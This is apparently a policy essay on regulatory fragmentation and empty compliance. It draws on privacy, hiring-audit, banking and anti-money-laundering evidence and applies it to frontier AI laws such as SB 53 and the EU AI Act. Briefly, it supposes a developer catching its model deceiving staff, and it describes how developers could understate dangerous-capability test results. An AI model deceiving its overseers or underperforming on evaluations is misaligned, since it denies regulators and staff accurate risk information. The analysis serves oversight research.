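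Waldman spent more than a week visiting another privacy team. The team worked hard on reports, policies and reviews, but nearly all of them were about giving users more choice. Its "comprehensive" review of the company's products looked only at privacy policies, consent buttons and notices about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize visitors. The review would probably not have caught a product that collected far more data than it needed. When Waldman pointed out this means-ends gap, the team's members seemed sincerely puzzled.

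Staff also changed the meaning of risk. The GDPR's impact assessments should identify risks to the people whose data a company uses, but many of the professionals Waldman met talked mainly about risks to the company, such as fines and lawsuits. Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals he asked agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." Waldman concedes that this focus has a benefit, since a possible fine of 4% of worldwide revenue makes executives pay attention to privacy when they otherwise might not.

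Many companies bought compliance products from outside suppliers. A privacy trade association's directory listed 51 suppliers of privacy technology in 2017 and 192 a year later. Some sold forms that Waldman describes as more than half complete before the customer wrote anything. Another advertised a single platform for complying with the GDPR, American health privacy law and federal information security rules.

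Such a product is a sensible response to fragmentation because it lets a company reuse its work. But if the template omits a risk, every customer may omit it too, under every law the template covers.

Outside assessments were not always much better. The first assessment of Google's privacy program under an FTC settlement, in 2012, concluded that the company had a process for identifying foreseeable privacy risks. According to Waldman, the evidence it cited was Google's own answers to the assessor's questions. He was working from a redacted copy, so the assessor may have seen more than he could. He also notes that the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook still allowed assessments based entirely on documents from the company.

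### What Waldman could not show

Waldman recruited many of his interviewees at conferences and through other interviewees, so they are not a representative sample of the industry. Two companies with worthless charts show that impact assessments can become worthless, but not how often they do. He also did not compare products that had gone through a serious assessment with similar products that had not. His research therefore cannot show how much privacy people would have had without these laws.

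He accepts that many companies take their privacy programs seriously and that many of the programs limit abusive uses of data. Others put more weight on this. The privacy lawyer Al Gidari told Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) that it was wrong to conclude that assessments were not working. Daniel Solove, who conducted the interview with Waldman and is himself a leading privacy scholar, thinks many privacy programs are generally a good thing, though he agrees that they have significant shortcomings. (Solove also runs a business that sells privacy training to companies.)

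### Strong privacy practice under vague laws

Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Ground*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about corporate privacy work. They compared the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom before the GDPR took effect, and conducted almost 100 interviews with corporate privacy officers, regulators and other specialists.

Mulligan and Bamberger's *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* found the strongest corporate privacy practices in Germany and the United States, where the law was more ambiguous. It reports that privacy officers in these two countries had the most power and the most influence over company strategy. France and Spain had more detailed rules, and companies there tended to concentrate on compliance procedures. The four European countries in the study all had to implement the same EU directive, but their companies' practices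 still differed.

This is surprising if Edelman's process starts with vague law, but a vague law can also make a privacy officer more useful. When the law lists the filings a company must make, the officer's job is largely done once the company has made them. But if the law prohibits "unfair" practices and an agency decides case by case what that means, someone has to predict what customers and regulators will object to, and that person needs to see new products before launch and have some say over them. Several American officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that they treated legal rules as a minimum and saw themselves as stewards of their customers' data.

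Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman partly because they interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with a reputation as leaders in the field, so their American findings probably describe the better companies. Waldman also talked to engineers, and had found in an earlier study (Waldman 2018) that many of them made privacy decisions ad hoc and put speed and efficiency first. Both accounts could be accurate for the same company, because a chief privacy officer can discuss customers' trust with the board while the engineers several levels below have only a chart with boxes to check.

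They also studied different periods. Some of the leading companies had set up privacy offices and assessments before any law required them, presumably because they saw a use for them. The GDPR then required such measures even of companies that saw no use for them. A practice that worked well for the companies that developed it may be much less effective when a reluctant company adopts it.

The most important difference is what regulators accepted as proof. A vague law lets a company decide what the law means, but the company will decide more carefully if it expects a regulator to question the result. The FTC raised that expectation in some ways and weakened it in others. Lawyers studied its settlements for hints about which practices it would attack next, which gave privacy officers an argument to use with their bosses. But the FTC also accepted assessments that repeated what the company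 had told the assessor. It brought only about ten privacy cases a year, so a company could reasonably expect to escape notice.

Several of Waldman's interviewees wanted more specific rules, which complicates the case for vague law. One chief privacy officer said that a clear legal requirement would make it much easier to argue for privacy with the company's executives. How much a specific rule helps depends largely on what it requires. The Texas Attorney General's office, for example, interpreted a general children's privacy law to mean that companies may not collect location data from anyone under 13, and a privacy officer can use that rule to change an app. A rule that requires a ten-page assessment may be just as specific, but the officer can use it only to get the assessment written.

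SB 53 specifies the topics a safety framework must cover but only vaguely defines how safe a model must be. This evidence suggests that the law's effect will depend heavily on whether California's Attorney General finds a way to challenge weak frameworks or pursues only missing ones.

### Counting consent banners

Researchers can count some of the results of empty compliance, though they cannot establish from interviews how common it is. EU law generally requires websites to get visitors' consent before using cookies to track them, and the GDPR sets conditions for valid consent. This is why a consent banner appears when someone opens a website in Europe.

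For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues collected the consent banners of 680 popular UK websites that used consent software from one of the five leading suppliers. Only 11.8% of the websites met all three of the minimum legal requirements tested: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be checked in advance.

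Their experiment with 40 people suggests why. Removing the refusal button from a banner's first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. A website that earns money from tracking therefore has a strong reason to hide the button, and the banner will still look compliant to most visitors.

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024), a much larger study, examined what happens after people refuse cookies. It used software to find and operate the banners on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Among websites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably still collected visitors' data after a refusal. This finding is uncertain because the software had to infer the purpose of each cookie. The two studies used different samples and tested different things, so they do not show whether compliance improved or worsened between 2020 and 2024.

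A consent banner that hides its refusal button visibly breaks the law. If the site records a refusal but ignores it, that is a policy-practice gap, and detecting it takes technical work. There may also be a means-ends gap, since even a lawful banner may protect people very little. Waldman cites the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who argues that people face too many of these choices to make them thoughtfully.

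Fragmented rules explain little of this. The GDPR is a single text that applies throughout the EU, and a banner with a pre-checked box fails its test for consent in every member state. National authorities enforce the GDPR separately, and uneven enforcement may have contributed. But website owners designed misleading banners because tracking was profitable and the chance of a penalty was low, not because too many different laws had exhausted their staff.

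The study of British websites also suggests a more efficient way to enforce the law. Five suppliers provided the software for all 680 banners, so a regulator could have improved hundreds of websites by persuading those suppliers to change their default designs, without investigating each site.

### A patchwork that reduced identity theft

American data-breach laws are a larger patchwork than the frontier AI laws, yet they appear to have done some good. California's, the first, took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws require a company to tell people when it loses control of their personal data. They differ on which data count, how quickly the company must notify people, and whether it must also notify a state official. Fifteen of them let individuals sue, according to a 2016 count that Waldman cites.

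States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could compare changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. Using reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

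This is a modest effect on one part of the problem, since thieves also steal identities in other ways, such as taking wallets or mail. The data are also imperfect, because people who receive a breach notice may check their bank accounts more carefully and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the law look less effective than it was. Still, this is an estimate of actual harm, which Waldman's research and the banner studies do not provide. The patchwork helped make the estimate possible, because if Congress had imposed one law on every state on the same day, researchers would have had no states without a law for comparison.

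*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) used more recent data and examined the laws' provisions separately. A basic duty to notify consumers had only a small effect. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches seemed to increase these reports by about 4%, possibly because people stop reading the notices when most of them do not matter.

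Several features make a breach notice harder to reduce to a formality than an impact assessment. The duty begins with an event, the loss of data, rather than with a company's opinion of its own risks. The notice contains a fact that the recipient did not know and can act on, for example by freezing their credit. And sending it costs the company money and customers even if no regulator ever reads it, so the company has a reason to protect its data better. (It also has a reason to hide the breach, which may be why notifying a regulator makes a difference.)

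Frontier AI laws contain duties of both kinds. A safety framework resembles an impact assessment, and the duty to report a critical safety incident is closer to a breach law. But incident reports under SB 53 go to a state office rather than to the people at risk, who in many cases could do little to protect themselves. The value of the reports therefore depends more on what the state does with them. Kesari's finding on low-risk breaches is also a reason not to define an incident too broadly, although officials who read a few reports a month are less likely to stop paying attention than consumers who receive dozens of notices.

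The breach laws show that fragmentation does not always lead to empty compliance, but they are not evidence that it helps. A single federal law that required notifying a regulator might have reduced identity theft more than the state laws did.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, applies a similar idea to AI. It covers software that uses machine learning to score, rank or classify people for a job or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must also post a summary of the results "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites and tell candidates that they use the software.

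The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the software recommends 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 36 of 150 female applicants (24%). The women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.80. If the software gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

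In American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign of discrimination, though not proof of it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The city relied on publicity instead. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that applicants were supposed to see that an employer used AI, read the audit and decide whether to apply, and that the prospect of losing applicants was supposed to push employers toward fairer software.

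*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit may also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the summary discloses this. Access is especially difficult because most employers rent their software. The city can regulate an employer in Manhattan, but the supplier that trained the model and holds its data may be elsewhere.

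In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied compliance during the law's first five months. They had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. The students found audits for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%). These numbers look very low, since available surveys indicate that hiring software is common.

### When a missing audit is lawful

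The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers software only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or can overrule conclusions people reached in other ways.

Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the interview and résumé 30% each, but not to one that gives the score 30% and the interview and résumé 35% each. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and an employer can change them with little effect on whom it hires, particularly if its interviewers know the score before they meet the candidate.

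Wright and colleagues listed seven reasons why an investigator might not find an audit or a notice. Some of them are lawful and others are not:

| Possible explanation | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use this kind of software | Yes |
| It uses the software but has decided that the law does not cover it | Yes, if it applied the definition correctly |
| It sent the notice to applicants by email or post | Yes, for the notice |
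| It does not know about the law | No |
| It is still looking for an auditor | No, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | No |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Probably not |

They called this situation "null compliance". The term describes only what the public knows, since nobody outside an employer can tell whether it is complying.

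The 18 audits are consistent with very different levels of compliance. They would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but 10% if 180 did. Without knowing how many employers use the software, the city cannot tell whether noncompliance is rare or widespread.

Employers that post nothing are a worse problem for a regulator than employers that openly break the law. The city could fine an employer that announced it used covered software and refused to commission an audit, and the fine would warn others. When an employer posts nothing, the city has no obvious reason to investigate it rather than hundreds of others. The city also cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, because it has no figures for these employers.

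Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.80. The published audits may come mainly from employers with good results, because employers with bad results have the strongest reason to keep them private or to decide that the law does not cover them. The high ratios could therefore reflect selective publication rather than mostly fair hiring software.

Here fragmentation does make compliance worse, by discouraging disclosure rather than by wasting time. The city requires an employer to publish statistics that a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use as evidence of discrimination, and no federal rule protects employers that publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year, assuming $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with a poor audit may find it cheaper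 to risk the fine than to publish. The two sets of rules do not truly conflict, since the employer could stop using the software. But a single authority that enforced both could remove the incentive to withhold results by, for example, giving employers time to fix problems they had disclosed.

### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This works poorly when people with reason to complain do not know that software evaluated them. The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

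The department received only two complaints about hiring software in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology company. The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the state's auditors checked the same 32 companies, they found at least 17 potential problems.

The companies in that comparison had published something, so null compliance does not explain why the department missed problems in the documents it had. The department apparently lacked the expertise, time or will to read them critically, and a stricter duty to publish would not have fixed this.

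The auditors also found that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Wright and colleagues had described the same difficulty. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. Five years after the city decided to regulate such tools, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how they affect employees.

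Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. Few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most are well known, so a missing safety framework would be conspicuous. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register. Incident reports are more like the hiring audits. A developer that catches a model deceiving its staff has to decide whether the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the developer decides that it doesn't, it owes California no report. Without a report, California can't tell whether the developer made that decision, had no incidents, or broke the law by not reporting one.

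## Evidence from financial regulation

Banks must report extensively on their business, and their loans regularly go bad, so researchers can check much about banks that New York City cannot check about employers. Economists have used such records to measure the cost to a company of answering to several regulators, and how honestly a bank rates its own risks when a bad rating is expensive.

### What several regulators cost a company

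The broadest measure of regulatory fragmentation covers every American industry. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, built it from the Federal Register, the daily journal in which US federal agencies publish their proposed rules, final rules and notices. They used software to sort the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, such as endangered species and health insurance, according to which words tend to appear together. They then worked out what share of each topic's words each agency had written in a given year, and scored the topic:

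Fragmentation = 1 − (the sum of the agencies' squared shares)

If the Federal Reserve wrote 95% of the words on a topic and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote 5%, the score would be 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.10. If each wrote half, the score would be 0.50. Nuclear materials and aviation inspections were among the least fragmented topics, with scores below 0.40, while government purchasing from small businesses scored about 0.95.

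The same software measured how much of each company's annual report concerned each topic. A company's score is the average of the topic scores, weighted by those shares. For example, a company that devotes 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.4 and 40% to one scoring 0.9 scores 0.60. Financial companies deal with relatively few topics, but many agencies regulate each one.

When a company's score rose, its costs tended to rise the next year, while its productivity, profitability and growth fell. The effects are modest. In the 2022 version of the study, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation raised overhead by about $1 for every $100 of assets. The study compared companies in the same industry, and the results were similar without companies whose assets had changed by more than 20% in a year. This makes it less likely that the pattern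 arose because fast-changing companies attract more regulators and also have higher costs.

This is good evidence that each extra regulator adds work, the first premise of the argument that fragmentation causes checkbox compliance. It gives less support to the premise that staff time is fixed, because companies facing more fragmentation hired more people. The data don't show whether the new hires were engineers or lawyers.

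Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that fragmentation was less harmful on topics where agencies wrote most of the documents jointly, presumably because the resulting rules were more consistent. This supports the view that similar rules cost less to follow than dissimilar ones. However, the effect of fragmentation on overhead was only about a fifth smaller for companies exposed mainly to such topics. Joint authorship is also a rough measure of consistency, since agencies can write matching rules separately.

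The study covers only federal agencies and measures costs to companies, not protection for the public. A company's overhead would also rise if several agencies each required it to install a useful safeguard.

### One rulebook and two examiners

Regulators can also apply the same rule differently. A state-chartered bank answers to the state's banking department and to a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Both examine matters such as the bank's capital, loans and management, then rate its soundness on the same scale, from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern).

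Regulators are normally hard to compare because banks can choose among them. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for instance, switched to a different federal regulator in 2007 after its existing ones had become more critical of its lending. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca et al., 2013) avoids this problem by studying banks whose state and federal examiners took turns. They alternated every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, on a schedule set in advance, so a bank could not arrange to see the more lenient examiner in a bad year. Any systematic difference between state and federal ratings of the same bank therefore had to come from the examiners.

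From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. They made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal examinations. Banks also began adjusting a few of their reported figures in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which suggests some window-dressing.

The leniency of state examiners seems to have contributed to bank distress and failures. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider than average was about 40% more likely to fall into severe distress later. State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners were going easy on banks in the hope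 of future jobs.

The researchers acknowledged that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures. The 2013 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* states that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, while the published abstract says only that it "may" do so. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks when CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, sent comments on an earlier draft. Their affiliation is a reason for some caution about a finding that favors federal regulators, although the examiners' ratings were official records.

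Federal and state regulators took turns examining banks in order to reduce duplication. A 1994 law encouraged federal regulators to accept a state examination in place of their own, so that banks would not face both in the same year. After the regulators began taking turns, overhead at these banks fell relative to similar banks outside the system. But their ratings also improved and they reported fewer bad loans, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to softer supervision.

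The similar wording of the three frontier AI laws therefore doesn't guarantee similar enforcement. If state officials protect local employers, California may be the most lenient of the three, because so many of the leading developers are based there. The problem would then be that officials review developers' paperwork less strictly, not that developers have more of it, as critics of fragmentation usually argue.

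### When banks rate their own loans

Frontier AI laws let a developer judge how dangerous its own model is. Bank regulators began relying on similar self-assessment under Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007.

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the older, standard approach, an unsecured loan to almost any German company required the same amount of capital. Basel II let banks calculate the amount with their own models instead. The most important input is the probability that the borrower will default within the next year. A bank that estimates a lower probability needs less capital.

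A bank had to show supervisors that it had used one of these models internally for at least three years, get their approval for it, and check it against actual losses every year. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks studied in *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) adopted the new approach.

These banks moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose estimated risk determined its capital and others whose estimated risk did not. It had to report estimates for both. Behn and colleagues compared them with what happened to the borrowers from 2008 to 2012:

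| Does the estimate affect required capital? | Average default probability reported | Actual default rate, by year |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 1.8% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| **Not yet** | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.6% |

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the next year. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected how much capital the bank had to hold. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than required.

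The recession after the 2008 financial crisis cannot easily explain the error, because the estimates that did not affect capital were accurate or too pessimistic in the same years. The banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, an average of 8.8%, compared with 7.9% on the others, so they probably had some idea of the real risk. Underreporting was worse at banks that were short of capital.

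Behn and colleagues found that banks generally did not lower their risk estimates when existing loans moved to the new approach, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. The error was larger for loans made after the reform, which suggests that banks began lending to companies that the models rated as safer than they were. The approved models ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately than the others, but they set the overall level of risk too low, and that level determined how much capital the bank needed.

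A dangerous-capability test result plays the same role for a frontier developer as a risk estimate does for a bank, but a high result means paying for new safeguards or delaying a release instead of holding extra capital. A developer can get a convenient answer from a pathogen test without falsifying it, either by no longer looking for better prompts once the model has passed or by treating a borderline score as a pass. The danger thresholds in Anthropic's earlier policy created this kind of incentive.

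The German banks were following one country's version of one agreement, so fragmentation did not cause their bias. They had a reason to underestimate risk and some freedom to do so. A frontier AI developer would have the same reason and freedom even under a single federal law.

### Technical compliance and effectiveness

Anti-money-laundering regulation is a rare case in which an official body scores formal compliance and results separately. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental organization, sets 40 standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow. Its assessors rate each country's technical compliance with every standard, which is whether the necessary laws, powers and institutions exist. They also give 11 ratings for effectiveness, which is whether the system achieves results such as convicting launderers and recovering their money.

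FATF (2022) published the average results for the 120 jurisdictions assessed since 2013:

| | Satisfactory ratings for technical compliance | Satisfactory ratings for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **FATF members** | 85% | 43% |
| **Members of regional bodies only** | 73% | 14% |
| **All** | 76% | 21% |

The gap is especially wide for rules meant to reveal who really owns a company. Of the jurisdictions, 52% had adequate laws, but only 9% were substantially effective. Many countries had also completed their national assessment of money-laundering risks less than a year before the assessors' visit, which left little time to act on it. FATF concluded that many countries still take a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

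Some of the gap comes from how FATF rates countries. It updates a country's technical rating when the country passes a new law, but the effectiveness ratings in these averages date from the original assessment and don't reflect any later improvement. The threshold for effectiveness is also high, since a "moderate" rating, which means a goal was achieved to some extent, counts as unsatisfactory.

Even so, there is little sign that results have improved since. According to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Key findings of the Basel AML Index 2025* (2025), the average country's vulnerability to money laundering barely changed in 2025, from 5.30 to 5.28 on a ten-point scale.

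FATF's standards are about as close to a single global rule as financial regulation gets, yet there is still a gap between legal compliance and effective enforcement. Pressure from FATF's assessments helped raise technical compliance from 36% in 2012 to 76%, but countries can pass a law much more easily than they can convict launderers. The Illinois audits check only legal compliance, so they will produce only the equivalent of FATF's technical compliance score.

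### Defensive reporting

Fear of punishment can also make a company report too much. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modeled the reports of suspicious transactions that banks must send to the government. A bank can be fined for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but reporting an innocent one costs it almost nothing. The bank therefore reports whenever the chance of laundering, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the cost of writing the report.

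Suppose a report costs a bank $100 and the fine for failing to report laundering is $100,000. The bank will report any transaction with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being laundering. If this produces 1,000 reports, 50 of them about real laundering, and investigators have time to check 500 at random, they will find about 25 cases.

If the government raises the fine to $1 million, the bank will report any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being laundering. It might send 20,000 reports, 60 of them about real laundering. The government has received more true reports than before, but investigators who check 500 will find only one or two. If the bank reported every transaction, its reports would give the government no information about which ones were suspicious.

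These numbers are invented, but Takáts argued that American experience fitted the model. As fines grew, banks filed more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of German loans. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks send only those they thought worth reading.

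Fragmentation can add to defensive reporting. Each state can fine a developer for the same unreported incident, while sending one report to three offices takes little more work than sending it to one, so the developer has reason to report less serious events. For now, the narrow definition of a critical safety incident and the small number of frontier developers should keep the number of reports manageable. The risk of excessive reporting would grow if legislators broadened the definition and raised the fines together.

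### Cosmetic compliance and section 404

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, criticizes internal compliance systems more broadly. American law often reduces a company's liability if the company can show that it had an effective compliance program. This makes sense only if such programs prevent wrongdoing, and Krawiec found little evidence that they did. A company can copy the visible parts of an effective program, such as a code of conduct and a training course, without changing how it does business, and courts struggle to tell the two kinds of program apart. She warned that the law could therefore deter too little wrongdoing and lead companies to spend heavily on programs that do not work.

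The best evidence against a general version of this criticism comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had only just passed when she wrote. Congress enacted it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess each year whether their company's internal controls would prevent serious errors in its accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Businesses complained loudly about the expense and the paperwork.

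In a 2008 study, Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues tested whether the controls mattered by examining accruals, the parts of a company's accounts that depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. Companies that disclosed weak controls had less reliable accruals. Accruals became more reliable at companies whose auditors later confirmed that they had fixed the weaknesses, but did not improve in the same way at companies that left the weaknesses in place.

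Section 404 first applied to companies with more than $75 million of publicly traded shares, so Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies on either side of that line. He found that the rule led to more cautious reported earnings, but it also imposed substantial costs and, on balance, reduced the small companies' market value. Investors apparently did not think the improvement in these companies' financial reporting was worth the cost.

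Section 404 had advantages that many of the programs Krawiec criticized lacked. An auditor with access to the company's records tested the controls, which had the specific purpose of keeping the accounts accurate. Bad accounting estimates also become apparent over time. If a company predicts that 2% of its customers will not pay and the figure turns out to be 10%, the error appears in the next year's accounts, but a developer that underestimates its AI model's ability to help make a pathogen may never find out.

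### What banks have that AI developers lack

Bank examiners can inspect a bank's loan files and question its managers, and the largest American banks have examiners working in their offices all year. Frontier AI developers have no official examiners, although some have recently admitted outside evaluators by agreement. The German banks underreported their risks even though supervisors had approved their models. A developer that doesn't need official approval for its tests probably has at least as much room to underreport its risks.

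Banks also have long records of losses. In 2008, the German study included 51,332 lending relationships in which the bank's own estimate determined its capital. A default rate of 1.8% would have meant about 924 defaults, and a rate of 2.5% about 1,283, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI cannot be checked this way. Suppose a developer estimates the annual risk of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 1,000, but the true risk is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90%, compared with 99% if the estimate were right, so ten such years would provide very little evidence about the developer's honesty or skill.

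Finally, banks and their supervisors agree on what they are measuring. In Germany, a company that defaults on one loan is normally in default on all of them, so two banks that estimate its chance of default are estimating the same thing. By contrast, two AI developers that both report a "low" risk of their models helping someone make a pathogen may have used different tests, thresholds and definitions of help.

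Less serious incidents could provide some of the missing record, because they happen more often than catastrophes. But SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many of them, such as a theft of model weights that injures nobody. Similarly, a bank would have very little data to correct its risk model if it recorded only defaults large enough to ruin it.

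## The first years of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These systems are AI products for uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. So far, only the rules for models can provide evidence of how companies respond to an authority with enforcement powers.

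### High-risk systems and late standards

The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and monitor the systems after selling them. The Act states these duties in general terms. Harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the details, and a company that follows the standards is presumed to meet the legal duties they cover.

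The standards were not ready in time. After complaints from industry and member states, legislators passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The amendments delayed the duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring and education, and the law firm Cooley describes the late standards as the main reason.

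| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement** | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices** | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| **Duties for general-purpose AI models** | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Commission's power to enforce those duties** | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

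Many national governments were not ready either. They have to enforce most of the high-risk rules, and each was supposed to name a single contact point by August 2, 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 (2026) cites in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This is an imperfect count of working authorities, because a government may have a capable regulator that it has not formally reported to the Commission, or may have reported an office with hardly any staff.

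### For and against the delay

To be ready by August 2026, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to decide for itself how accurate the software must be and how to test it, then document its choices. If the standard later required a different test, the company would have had to start again. Many such companies would probably have bought a template and filled it in, as they did under the GDPR. Cooley says the extra time is meant to let businesses build "meaningful compliance programs" around finished standards.

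The delay also favors companies that did nothing. Competitors that prepared for the original date paid for work they did not yet need, much like the companies that prepared for Colorado's original act. Companies that have seen one deadline move may expect the next to move too.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market before December 2, 2027, only if the provider substantially modifies it after that date. A company that launches ranking software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting those duties. It also has a reason to avoid major improvements, because they could end the exemption. The delay to the high-risk duties gives companies 16 more months to launch exempt products.

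The delay is fairly easy to defend, since companies could not follow standards that did not exist. The exemption is harder to defend, because legislators could have postponed the duties and still required products launched during the delay to meet them eventually.

The Omnibus also reduces fragmentation within the EU's own legislation by removing some duplication. AI in machinery will mostly follow the EU's machinery rules instead of two sets of requirements, and the Commission must ask for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and older product laws.

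A provider can decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. To simplify the law, the Commission proposed that such providers no longer have to register their systems in an EU database, but legislators kept a simplified form of registration. New York City has no similar requirement for employers that decide its hiring law does not cover them, which is partly why the city cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. European authorities will at least have a list of providers that claimed the exemption, although a provider that ignores the law will not be on it.

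### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Like SB 53, it lets developers set many of their own risk limits, but it calls for more evidence.

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a report on each new model. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads five exchanges from a pathogen test can see whether the questions came from a textbook, which a summary score would not show. Under the Code, evaluators must also draw out a model's abilities about as well as a likely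 attacker could. This requirement addresses a weakness Anthropic found in 2024 in some of its own tests, which had omitted basic prompting techniques.

The Code also requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for developers, explains that the people responsible must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. It is harder for a developer to show that the person responsible for a risk had enough computing power to test for it than to put four names on an organization chart. The resource requirement directly addresses the shortages that can make testing superficial.

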